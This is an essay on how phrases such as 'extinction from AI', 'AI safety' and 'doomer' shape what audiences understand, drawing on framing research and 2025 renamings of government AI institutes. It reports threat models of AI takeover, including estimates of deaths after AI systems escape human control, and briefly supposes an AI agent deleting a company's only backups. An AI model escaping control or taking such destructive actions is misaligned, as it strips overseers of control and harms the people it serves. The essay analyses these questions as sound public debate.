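# How the Wording of AI Risk Changes What Audiences Understand: "Extinction from AI", "AI Safety" and Other Accurate Phrases

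## How accurate phrases can lead to different beliefs

Accurate descriptions of the same risk from artificial intelligence (AI) can leave listeners with different beliefs. Suppose a researcher thinks that advanced AI systems might one day kill every human being. She could accurately tell an audience either "There is a risk of extinction from AI" or "AI could kill everyone on Earth." Anyone who hears "kill everyone" knows that she is talking about deaths. Someone who hears "extinction" may know it too, or may think she means the end of certain jobs, since people also speak of the extinction of trades and languages.

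A *reading* is what a listener takes a phrase to mean, whatever the speaker meant. "AI safety" has more than one reading. Specialists mostly use it for work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, but some listeners hear a call to stop building AI systems. A listener may also understand exactly what a researcher claims and think it is nonsense, or believe it and do nothing about it.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

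Much of the argument over the word "extinction" goes back to a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. The *Statement on AI Risk* reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

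CAIS deliberately kept its statement to 22 words. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*) that a short statement could unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or about the remedies, and that a long list of proposed interventions "dilutes the message". Two months earlier, an open letter had demanded a six-month pause on the largest models, and few people from the leading laboratories had signed it. CAIS also wanted to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts shared the concern.

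The sentence's design succeeded in attracting signatures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher whose forecasts are among the bleakest, told Fast Company in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* that the sentence "sounds true" both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who expects AI to kill everyone by default. The same wording that made it easy to sign also left readers to fill in a good deal, since it does not contain the word "human" and gives no mechanism, date or probability.

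Paraphrases soon filled some of the gaps in different ways. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) changed "alongside" to "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote of an "existential threat" and of a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Fast Company described a threat to the existence of "the world as we know it", which a reader could take to mean anything from mass death to a bad recession.

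Three terms need keeping apart here, because writers on AI swap them freely:

- *Human extinction* is the death of every human being.
- *Existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even with billions of people alive under it.
- *Disempowerment* is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, with or without mass death.

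Every risk of human extinction is an existential risk, but some existential risks, such as permanent disempowerment, would leave people alive. Someone who expects AI systems to run the world while people live comfortably but have no say expects disempowerment, and can sincerely deny that AI threatens extinction. A journalist who replaces "extinction" with "existential threat" therefore broadens the claim. Usage is unsettled even in the Center for AI Safety's press release, where Hendrycks lists disempowerment among the "immediate" risks, next to misinformation, and names a threat to human existence separately. He presumably meant something nearer and milder than a permanent loss of control.

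### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

In social science, a *framing effect* is a change in people's judgement caused by how something is presented. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) sorted the research into two kinds, and *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) keeps the same division.

*Equivalence framing* presents the same facts in logically interchangeable words. "AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping us out" and "we have a 90 percent chance of surviving AI" are an example. Equivalent phrases don't have to include numbers. In surveys from the mid-1970s that Druckman cites, 44 to 48 percent of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22 percent would "forbid" it.

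*Emphasis framing* means stressing one true aspect of a subject over another. For example, one speaker may talk about how AI affects jobs and another about loss of control over AI. Both may be right, but they draw attention to different facts.

The standard demonstration of equivalence framing comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 saw the outcomes as lives saved:

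- Program A saves 200 people.
- Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Here 72 percent chose A and 28 percent chose B. Another group, of 155, saw the outcomes as deaths:

- Under Program C, 400 people die.
- Under Program D there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 die.

This time, only 22 percent chose the certain outcome, C, and 78 percent chose the gamble, D. Yet if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C describe the same outcome, and B and D describe the same gamble. All four programs have an expected result of 200 survivors. Describing the results as deaths instead of survivors lowered the share choosing certainty by 50 percentage points.

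Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life counts for a little less than the one before. "Saved" sets the reference point at 600 dead, while "die" sets it at nobody dead. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain rescue of 200 is more attractive than a one-third chance of rescuing everybody. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble is more attractive than the certain loss. The theory also allows for people over- or underweighting the stated probabilities, which complicates the calculation but doesn't change the direction of the preferences here.

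Later research has also found the effect, but at a smaller size than in the original study. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts it at about 0.60 standard deviations, roughly the gap between 65 and 35 percent. The original effect was nearly twice as large on a comparable scale. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, found the effect among 88,181 people in 47 countries during the first months of a real epidemic.

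The two versions may not be equivalent to the people who read them. In *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) reports giving people a similar problem and then asking what they thought the numbers meant. Sixty-four percent had read "200" or "400" as "at least" that many, 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so for most participants the two versions described different outcomes. The framing effect appeared only among those who read the numbers as "at least".

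The evidence against this result is fairly strong. In an earlier test, Mandel added the word "exactly" to the options, and the gap between the frames shrank from 32 percentage points (58 against 26 percent) to 16 (59 against 43). Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, pointed out that this shrinkage was not statistically significant. They repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group instead of about 38, and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in place. Mandel also reported that the effect vanished when he spelled out both halves of each outcome (so many saved, so many not), but DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that it persists. Differences in how people read the numbers therefore do not explain the effect away. Still, Mandel asked a question that most framing researchers had skipped,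 and found that most of his participants did not read a plain number the way the experimenters did.

If "200" can be read in several ways, so can "extinction", and most choices of wording about AI are further from equivalent than those in the disease problem. Replacing "extinction" with "disempowerment" changes the claim, and talking about jobs instead of loss of control gives the audience different information. Brugman recounts that some framing researchers would drop emphasis frames from the field because, when opinion shifts, nobody can tell whether the presentation or the content caused it. She replies that politicians and journalists mostly do choose between aspects of a subject, so research limited to equivalent wordings would miss most of public debate. Both points seem right, so a shift in opinion between two AI messages needs a good deal of interpretation.

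### Three routes from wording to belief

Wording can act on a listener in at least three ways, and the reactions to the CAIS statement contain an example of each.

**The listener picks another meaning.** The computer-security writer Schneier signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that the headlines had surprised him, because he did not think that AI threatened human extinction. He had overlooked the word "extinction" and taken the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons to mean that AI was a danger worth serious effort but not panic. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* notes that "alongside" may suggest equal importance, the same rough class of danger, or merely a place on a list. It adds that people might take the claim to be about job loss. According to an unverified reader comment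 under Schneier's post, the print edition of the British newspaper Metro presented it that way.

The statement's accuracy could not have prevented these misunderstandings. A sentence's truth depends on what the speaker's words mean, but listeners have to choose among the possible meanings. They do this using what they already know about the subject, who is talking, and what appears next to the sentence on the page. For example, "Some of the signatories run AI companies" would be true if all of them did, yet nearly everyone who heard it would conclude that some do not. When newspaper readers saw the word "extinction", they had plenty of context that suggested other dangers. A few paragraphs below the CAIS sentence, Roose mentioned fears that AI would spread propaganda and eliminate millions of white-collar jobs. Those dangers were familiar, so it was sensible for readers to guess that experts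 were worried about them.

**Listeners infer something about the speaker from the choice of words.** That inference becomes part of the message, even when the alternative wording is logically equivalent. If a politician says that a third of voters oppose a policy, rather than that two-thirds support it, listeners may gather that she is against it. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, concluded that two frames are fully equivalent only when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

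Critics have often inferred that people who warn about AI want money or power. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, observed that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed regulations that would entrench their own position. They warned against people who want to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters". The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) also questioned whether the warning was a marketing ploy. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter on the site of the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, is suspicious of activists instead, and treats many warnings as the work of a coalition that looks for arguments to slow AI down. The letter expresses respect for anyone who sincerely fears extinction,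 but objects to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. Searching for better wording can therefore increase distrust. None of these critics had trouble with the word "extinction", so a clearer definition would not have changed their minds. A handful of published commentaries cannot establish how many ordinary listeners draw the same inferences.

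**The listener understands the phrase, but it changes what comes to mind and how the matter feels.** In the research that Druckman reviews, people tended to support more government spending on the poor when they heard that it would help poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they heard that it would raise taxes. This could happen without anyone misunderstanding "spending", because the two descriptions brought different considerations to mind and people judged by those.

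A reader can understand the word "extinction", trust the people using it, and still object to the wording, as a professor of AI did in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. He took the word in its dictionary sense, the dying out of a species. He knew many of the signatories and said that they "certainly mean well". He objected because the wording left people with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it, and he wanted a specific account of how the extinction of eight billion people could come about. The signatories, however, may not have considered alarm a bad result.

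All three routes can lead to the same poll answer. A person who disagrees with the CAIS statement may have read "alongside" as "equal to", may distrust the executives who signed it, or may understand it but be put off by talk of doom. A definition helps only if she misread the statement. If she distrusts the signatories, a different messenger might help. If the talk of doom puts her off, the speaker would have to change the phrase or its context. To find out which reason applies, someone has to ask her what she thinks the statement says before asking whether she agrees with it.

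## What "extinction from AI" and "AI safety" can be taken to mean

The words of a phrase limit what listeners can take it to mean, and the limits on "extinction from AI" are loose. It has at least four readings:

- Every human being dies, and AI is the cause.
- People survive, but AI systems run the world and humanity never regains control.
- Occupations or ways of life die out, as in "the extinction of the travel agent".
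- Successors, such as intelligent machines or heavily altered descendants of today's people, take the place of human beings.

"Extinction from AI" can be read in all these ways because extinction happens to kinds of thing, and kinds end in different ways. A species ends when its last member dies, while an occupation such as travel agent can end when the last agent finds other work, even if all the former agents are still alive. The phrase leaves out what goes extinct, so each listener has to fill it in.

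The word "from" in "extinction from AI" marks AI as the cause, as it does cold in "deaths from cold", but it fits "job losses from AI" equally well. A listener can't tell from it whether an AI system would pursue its own goals, a terrorist would use one to design a virus, or an economy full of software would stop needing people.

The rest of the CAIS sentence supports more than one reading. "Societal-scale" describes mass unemployment about as well as it describes mass death. Pandemics and nuclear war kill people, which counts against reading "extinction" as job loss, but no pandemic has come close to killing everyone. A reader can therefore take the sentence to mean a disaster with many survivors.

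A listener can hear a loss of control in the phrase only by taking "extinction" loosely, as the end of whatever matters about us. That is easier with "the extinction of humanity" than with "human extinction", because "humanity" has several senses. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from the dictionary sense, all living human beings, in which humanity ends when the last person dies. She then imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason and, separately, a world in which everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a global tyranny. She suspects most people would not say humanity had survived in the wretched world, even though its inhabitants are alive. She has no survey to support this, but her cases show how a competent speaker could call permanent subjugation the end of humanity.

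A speaker can close off some of these readings by changing a few words. The table compares four wordings.

| Wording | Everyone dies | People survive without control | Jobs or ways of life end | Successors replace humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extinction" | Open | Open, if taken loosely | Open | Open |
| "Human extinction" | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open |
| "Everyone on Earth dies" | Open | Closed | Closed | Open only if people die first |
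| "Extinction, as from nuclear war" | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |

The word "extinction" on its own is the least clear of the four, and its vagueness makes it easier to accept. A designer who expects AI to end her trade can agree that there is a risk of extinction from AI without thinking about mass death, so the speaker can learn little from her agreement about what she fears.

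### "Human extinction" and the question of successors

Adding "human" to "extinction from AI" makes it harder to read the phrase as being about jobs, because "human" refers to a species, not an occupation. The new phrase is just as accurate if the speaker meant human beings all along. Fewer people may agree with it, though, since the designer now has to decide whether she believes in a much larger disaster.

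"Human extinction" doesn't imply that anything kills anyone. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres points out that if everyone freely decided not to have children, the species would disappear without anyone dying early. The phrase also doesn't specify what counts as human, and Torres has argued that some of the people most worried about extinction define "human" in an unusual way.

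Torres made the argument less than two weeks after the CAIS statement, in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (2023), and distinguished three things that the phrase could mean:

- *Terminal extinction*: Homo sapiens dies out forever.
- *Final extinction*: Homo sapiens dies out and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction*: humans have successors, but these lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

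Torres thinks most people have terminal extinction in mind. But worries about extinction from AI developed among transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human biology, and longtermists, who give the far future great weight in present decisions. According to Torres, people in these movements ultimately care about avoiding final and normative extinction. They would not regard it as a tragedy if conscious, flourishing digital beings replaced us, and some would celebrate. Torres's *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), a peer-reviewed restatement, concludes that two people can both say they oppose human extinction when one wants to preserve our species and the other would happily see something "superior" replace it.

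Torres has good evidence that some people think this way. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that keeping humanity as it is forever might "squander our legacy". The philosopher Derek Shiller has published a speculative argument for engineering our own extinction to make room for artificial creatures with better lives. Finneron-Burns reports that Nick Bostrom, whose work made the subject famous, defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which need not be biological.

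Torres's argument is weaker when applied to the CAIS statement. Torres grants that not every signatory shares the worldview, and quotes none of them explaining "extinction" in this way. The senses also largely coincide in the scenario that the warnings are about. If an AI with the wrong goals killed everyone and went on making paperclips, Torres would count that as both terminal and normative extinction. A listener who takes "human extinction" to mean the end of our species has therefore understood the danger, although the future that some of the speakers hope for might surprise her.

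Technical definitions of extinction sometimes make an exception for successors, which few listeners would guess. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on the risk of AI systems escaping human control, counts it as extinction if an AI takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He makes an exception if people make an informed choice to turn themselves into "very inhuman beings".

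### "Everyone on Earth dies"

This wording closes the gaps by referring to individual people rather than to humanity as a kind. Everyone now on Earth will die anyway, so it is more precise to say that AI kills them. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares used this wording in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Albergotti (2025) called "unambiguously titled" in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described the same idea as the argument that the current path to superintelligent AI "will kill everyone".

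This wording is harder to believe because a listener can no longer take it in a milder sense. Rethink Priorities raised the possibility of a trade-off, in which naming a more severe outcome makes a message less believable. Yudkowsky accepts that risk. Asked about sounding alarmist, he told Albergotti that some people might be turned off, but that somebody had to describe what was happening and see how the world responded.

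People who take AI takeover seriously disagree about whether the wording is accurate. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth. Greenblatt accepts something close to this. He expects that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, their industrial growth would kill everyone as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans.

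He doubts that the indifference would be complete. Sparing humanity would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, which he estimates would lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Because that loss is so small, even a very slight wish to keep people alive might save them. The AI might have such a wish itself, or it might trade with someone who did, such as aliens. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive exists and is enough at roughly 70 percent. The lower figure allows for cases where the motive would not be enough, such as several AIs racing one another for resources.

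His estimate of the chance of literal extinction, given a takeover, has three parts:

- about 15 percent from industrial expansion
- about 4 percent from AI systems that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them
- about 5 percent from the violence of the takeover itself

Together these come to roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he guesses that about 35 percent of people die. That adds another quarter of humanity on average, so his expected death toll is about half of everyone alive.

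A commenter on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring a little about something doesn't mean devoting a little of one's resources to it. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling one percent of his pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly valued human survival might still prefer one more galaxy, even if that galaxy was a tiny share of the total. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to make small sacrifices in actual decisions. He argued that humans care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. Another reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover. The disagreement is about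 the preferences of systems that nobody has built, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

A speaker's choice of verb matters a good deal. Greenblatt's estimate contradicts "If AI takes over, everyone dies", but it supports "AI could kill everyone". If the chance of a takeover were 20 percent, his figures would imply about a 5 percent chance of extinction, and few people would board a plane with those odds. But even if a takeover were certain, his figures would contradict Yudkowsky's claim, made in Time in 2023 and quoted by Torres, that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

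He doesn't think the difference should change what people do, because humanity would lose control and the future would probably be much worse whether extinction after a takeover is 10 or 90 percent likely. That seems right for someone deciding whether to try to prevent a takeover. But a parent who mainly wants to know whether her children would live has good reason to care about the number, and she may feel misled if she later learns that the speaker expected many people to survive.

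Speakers who share Greenblatt's view could say that AI might kill billions of people and take control from the rest. This is more accurate, but the audience has to take in two claims. "Existential risk" covers both outcomes in two words, but listeners probably don't understand it that way. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, also by Torres, suggests that most people take the term to mean total human extinction. Specialist writing can merge the senses too, as when the review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) treats the term as interchangeable with extinction risk for its own purposes.

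### "Extinction, as from nuclear war"

A comparison can make a word's meaning clear without defining it. People associate nuclear war with deaths, so a listener who hears AI mentioned alongside it should think of deaths rather than redundancies. Rethink Priorities suggested that this might be a benefit of the CAIS wording, because naming pandemics and nuclear war could stop people from thinking the claim was only about problems such as job loss.

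That is a conjecture. Everyone in its survey saw the comparison, so the survey could not show whether readings would have differed without it. If the print edition of Metro did present the statement as a warning about jobs, the comparison does not always prevent that reading.

The comparison is also somewhat inaccurate, because nuclear war would probably not cause extinction. Truthdig cites a study in which about 3 billion people survive a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. A listener who knows this may conclude that "extinction" is an exaggeration for both AI and nuclear war. One who doesn't may accept the comparison but picture something very different from a gradual loss of control, such as a sudden war in which governments use AI as a weapon, or an AI that gets hold of the missiles.

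Comparing AI to other risks can also lead people who might have worried about AI on its own to argue that it is less urgent than nuclear weapons, as some of Rethink Priorities' respondents did. A speaker who only wants to make clear that "extinction" doesn't refer to jobs can more simply say "human extinction", or say that AI could kill people.

### Lost jobs and extinction as one problem

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, calls unemployment and extinction from AI "basically the same issue" in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026). Someone who hears "extinction" and thinks of unemployment has misread the word, but in her view may be closer to the subject than it seems.

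Grace assumes that developers will build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that independently pursue goals, and fail to give those agents the right goals. People would then share the world with more capable competitors whose goals differ from theirs. An AI could deliberately exterminate humanity, but she regards that as an extreme case. Humans normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and she expects AI to beat them at all of it. If nobody is worth employing, people are unlikely to still do well at political strategy. Unemployment would be the most visible part of a general loss of power, and the ruin could come in "a trillion small familiar ways".

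Grace allows that unemployment could happen without extinction if developers built AI that cared about people in the right way, and that a very competent AI might kill everyone before they lost their jobs. But she compares asking which of the two worries someone more to asking whether they wear a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

The weak point is that unemployment does not itself cause extinction. If one man owned all the AI systems and they obeyed him, everyone else might be out of work and powerless, but he and his family would still have plenty to eat, so humanity would survive. Grace can reply that her premises rule out obedient AI, but then the danger comes from AI systems with the wrong goals, and unemployment is only a sign of how capable they are. Mass unemployment might also provoke a ban on advanced AI, which would make extinction less likely. And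 if AI went from useful to overwhelming within months, there might be no time for mass unemployment first.

Grace's argument is most persuasive if progress is gradual and AI systems end up with goals of their own. Even then, "many people will lose their jobs" and "everyone may die" are different claims. Someone thinking only of the first will reasonably ask for retraining and unemployment benefits, which would do nothing about an AI that no longer needed people. A speaker who agrees with Grace can supply the missing steps by saying that AI that does every job better than we do could also outcompete us for money and political power, and that we might not survive that.

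### The senses of "AI safety"

"AI safety" has an even wider spread of uses. They include:

- Product reliability, so that a medical chatbot does not get a dose wrong.
- Content rules, which determine what a chatbot refuses to write.
- Prevention of misuse, such as people making fake sexual images of a classmate.
- Prevention of catastrophes, including human extinction and permanent loss of control.
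- A policy of slowing or stopping the development of AI.

A person can want some of these and dislike others. A father may strongly favour content rules for his daughter's chatbot and think that talk of takeover is silly. A researcher who worries about takeover may find rules against swearing irrelevant, or even resent them for making the field look prim. Both could say they support AI safety while agreeing on very little.

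Part of the trouble is grammatical. English speakers put two nouns side by side without saying how they relate, and listeners work that out from what they know about the world. Fire safety means protecting people from fire, while child safety means protecting children. Road safety means protecting people on roads, and food safety means that food doesn't poison the people who eat it. These phrases don't confuse people because everyone already knows that fires hurt people and that children get hurt.

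Most people have no such settled knowledge about AI. They could take "AI safety" to mean protecting people from AI, protecting AI systems from tampering, using AI with care, or using AI to protect people, for instance with cameras that detect when a worker isn't wearing a helmet. A listener who settles on protecting people from AI still has to work out which harm the speaker means, which could be anything from a wrong drug dose to human extinction.

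Listeners may take "AI safety" to mean slowing or stopping AI, although the grammar of the phrase does not imply it. They may associate the phrase with a halt because some people who work on AI safety call for one. They may also reason that the surest precaution against a dangerous machine is not to build it. "Gun safety" is similarly ambiguous in the United States, where it can mean keeping a pistol in a locked box or supporting stricter gun laws.

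### Ng's objection to the term

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, would rather drop "AI safety" because it presupposes that AI, the underlying technology, can be unsafe. He compares the term to "laptop safety". People can use a laptop well or irresponsibly, but he doesn't consider laptops safe or unsafe in themselves, and he thinks the same of AI as a general-purpose technology. In his view, the harm lies in applications such as deepfake pornography. He prefers "responsible AI" because it puts the duty on the people who build and use the applications.

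Ng is right that the term carries a presupposition, but it presupposes only that AI can be unsafe, not that it is inherently unsafe. "Food safety" presupposes the same about food and does not put people off eating. Laptops are not a clear example, since their batteries can catch fire and manufacturers test them for it.

The best reply uses an exception that Ng makes. He points out that an aeroplane can be so badly built that even a skilled and attentive pilot is likely to have an accident, and that the danger then lies in the construction. Some AI systems could fail in the same way. Suppose a careful user asks an AI agent to free up space on a company's computers, and the agent deletes the only backups. Her request was innocent, and the fault lies in how the developers trained the agent. The takeover scenarios are similar, since they involve AI systems that act against their developers' intentions.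 Ng may consider those scenarios science fiction, but that is a disagreement about what AI systems will do, which renaming the field can't settle.

Part of Ng's point still holds despite the reply. "AI" covers spam filters and chess programs as well as autonomous agents, so "Is AI safe?" has no general answer, although "Is this system safe?" often does. His own term, "responsible AI", is also imprecise. Read literally, it describes an AI that is responsible, and at one point Ng writes "responsible [use of] AI" to clarify that he means the use. The term also draws attention to users and away from systems that fail even when people use them carefully.

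Ng wants the new vocabulary partly for its effect on policy. He believes the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, and he hopes talk of responsible use will speed up AI's benefits. He evidently takes "AI safety" partly in the "slow or stop" sense, though his stated objection is to the phrase's logic.

### "Doomer"

The word "doomer", a mostly unfriendly label for people who worry about AI catastrophe, also has several meanings. It can refer to someone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to be worth sacrifices to prevent, someone who thinks it very likely but still wants to fight it, or a fatalist who has given up. The fatalist sense is common in arguments about climate change, but few people who worry about AI are fatalists. In other conversations, a doomer is someone who expects AI to put artists out of work, so this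 word, too, can lead people to confuse death with unemployment.

Truthdig uses "AI doomers" for people who claim that AI will annihilate everyone, and places Hinton and Bengio on the doomer "bandwagon". Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent, while Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that gives no probability. Readers who learn only that all three are doomers will probably assume they make the same forecast.

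The label also mixes up a forecast with a policy, much as "AI safety" can mix up a field of research with a demand to stop. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may want a ban, because 5 percent is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, while someone who puts it at 50 percent may work for an AI company because she thinks careful people should build the technology first. The writer Rob Bensinger proposed separate terms for forecasts and policies, but none has caught on. He used "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI with broadly human-level abilities. People who put the risk at around 2 to 20 percent would be "AGI-wary", those between 20 and 80 percent "AGI-alarmed", and those above 80 percent "AGI-grim". Other terms described views on whether and when to build AGI.

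## How "AI safety" has been heard in politics and public debate

In the first half of 2025, two governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the American vice-president began a speech by saying that AI safety was not his subject. Politicians rarely explain what they take a term to mean, but the words they contrast it with or replace it with give clues. A new name is weak evidence of what an institute does, however, because a government can change either the name or the duties without changing the other.

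### Vance's speech in Paris

In February 2025, France hosted a successor to the 2023 AI Safety Summit under the title AI Action Summit. On 11 February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates in Paris that he had not come to talk about "AI safety" and would talk about "AI opportunity" instead.

The contrast between safety and opportunity makes sense only if the two compete. Someone who takes "AI safety" to mean reliable products would see no competition, because hospitals are more likely to buy a medical chatbot that gets the doses right. In the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance mostly treats safety as restraint. He warns that restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology, and says the AI future will be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

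He also doubted that everyone who asks for safety rules is sincere. When a "massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Critics of the CAIS statement had raised much the same suspicion two years earlier.

Yet Vance supported several things that many specialists would call AI safety. He promised to protect American AI from "theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which was dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. He also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". He seems to have objected more to the regulation he associated with the term than to the aim of preventing harm. The R Street Institute, a think tank, understood the speech similarly.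 Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting "risk-averse" European-style regulation.

The speech did not change any agency's duties. It is also poor evidence that the word "safety" turned Vance against the rules, since he would presumably have opposed them if their supporters had called them reliability standards. Politicians choose their contrasts for effect, so Vance may have understood what specialists mean by "AI safety" and still found it a useful name for what he opposed.

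### The UK's AI Security Institute

Three days later Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body whose scientists test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In his *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the change matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". He said its researchers were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

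Kyle seems to have thought that "safety" might make people think of policing speech, while "security" would make them think of weapons and hackers. He may have been right, but he cited no poll or interviews, either at the time or ten days later, when he repeated the claim in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

It is less clear whether the institute's work changed. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But the release also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, and Kyle told the committee chair that other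 programmes in his department dealt with bias. The institute therefore gained work on crime. Hogarth's remark suggests that it had never done much on bias, so it may have given up little.

Kyle dropped the word "safety", but the institute's remit still included the possibility of losing control of AI. He began his Munich speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", then raised one of their main concerns himself, saying that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and must be avoided "at all costs".

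The new name suits that subject less well than the old one. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes earlier researchers who define security as protection from deliberate threats, such as an adversary, and safety as protection from situations likely to cause harm. By those definitions, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus is a security problem, while an AI system that escapes control without anyone intending harm is a safety problem, unless the system itself counts as the adversary. Someone who knew only the new name could reasonably guess that the institute protects computers from hackers.

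Outsiders disagreed about what the renaming meant. The technology site eWeek, in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, reported a clear move away from a "risk-averse stance". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a turn towards defence and national security. Kyle's emphasis on the UK institute's work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory gives that interpretation some support. eWeek's interpretation is harder to reconcile with the speech, in which Kyle warned that the safeguards on existing models were insufficient and that people could get round them in every model the institute had tested.

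### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". Lutnick was describing "security" as a pretext less than four months after Kyle had adopted it as the word that would reassure people.

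The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the centre some of the safety institute's duties and adds new ones. The centre stays inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. Much as the safety institute did, it makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and tests AI systems for abilities that could threaten national security. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards. These added aims are commercial and diplomatic, and a body could pursue them without making any AI system less dangerous.

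The department also told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", "such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It did not list loss of control, although Kyle had named it. The list was not exhaustive, but in 2025 it would have been hard to call an AI takeover demonstrable, since the worst scenarios involved systems that nobody had built.

Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The testing programme supports MacKenzie's reading, while the instruction to resist foreign regulation supports Carvao's. Carvao's best evidence is the list of duties,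 because American priorities would have changed just as much if Lutnick had issued the same list and kept the old name, though probably fewer people would have noticed.

### The 2023 pause letter

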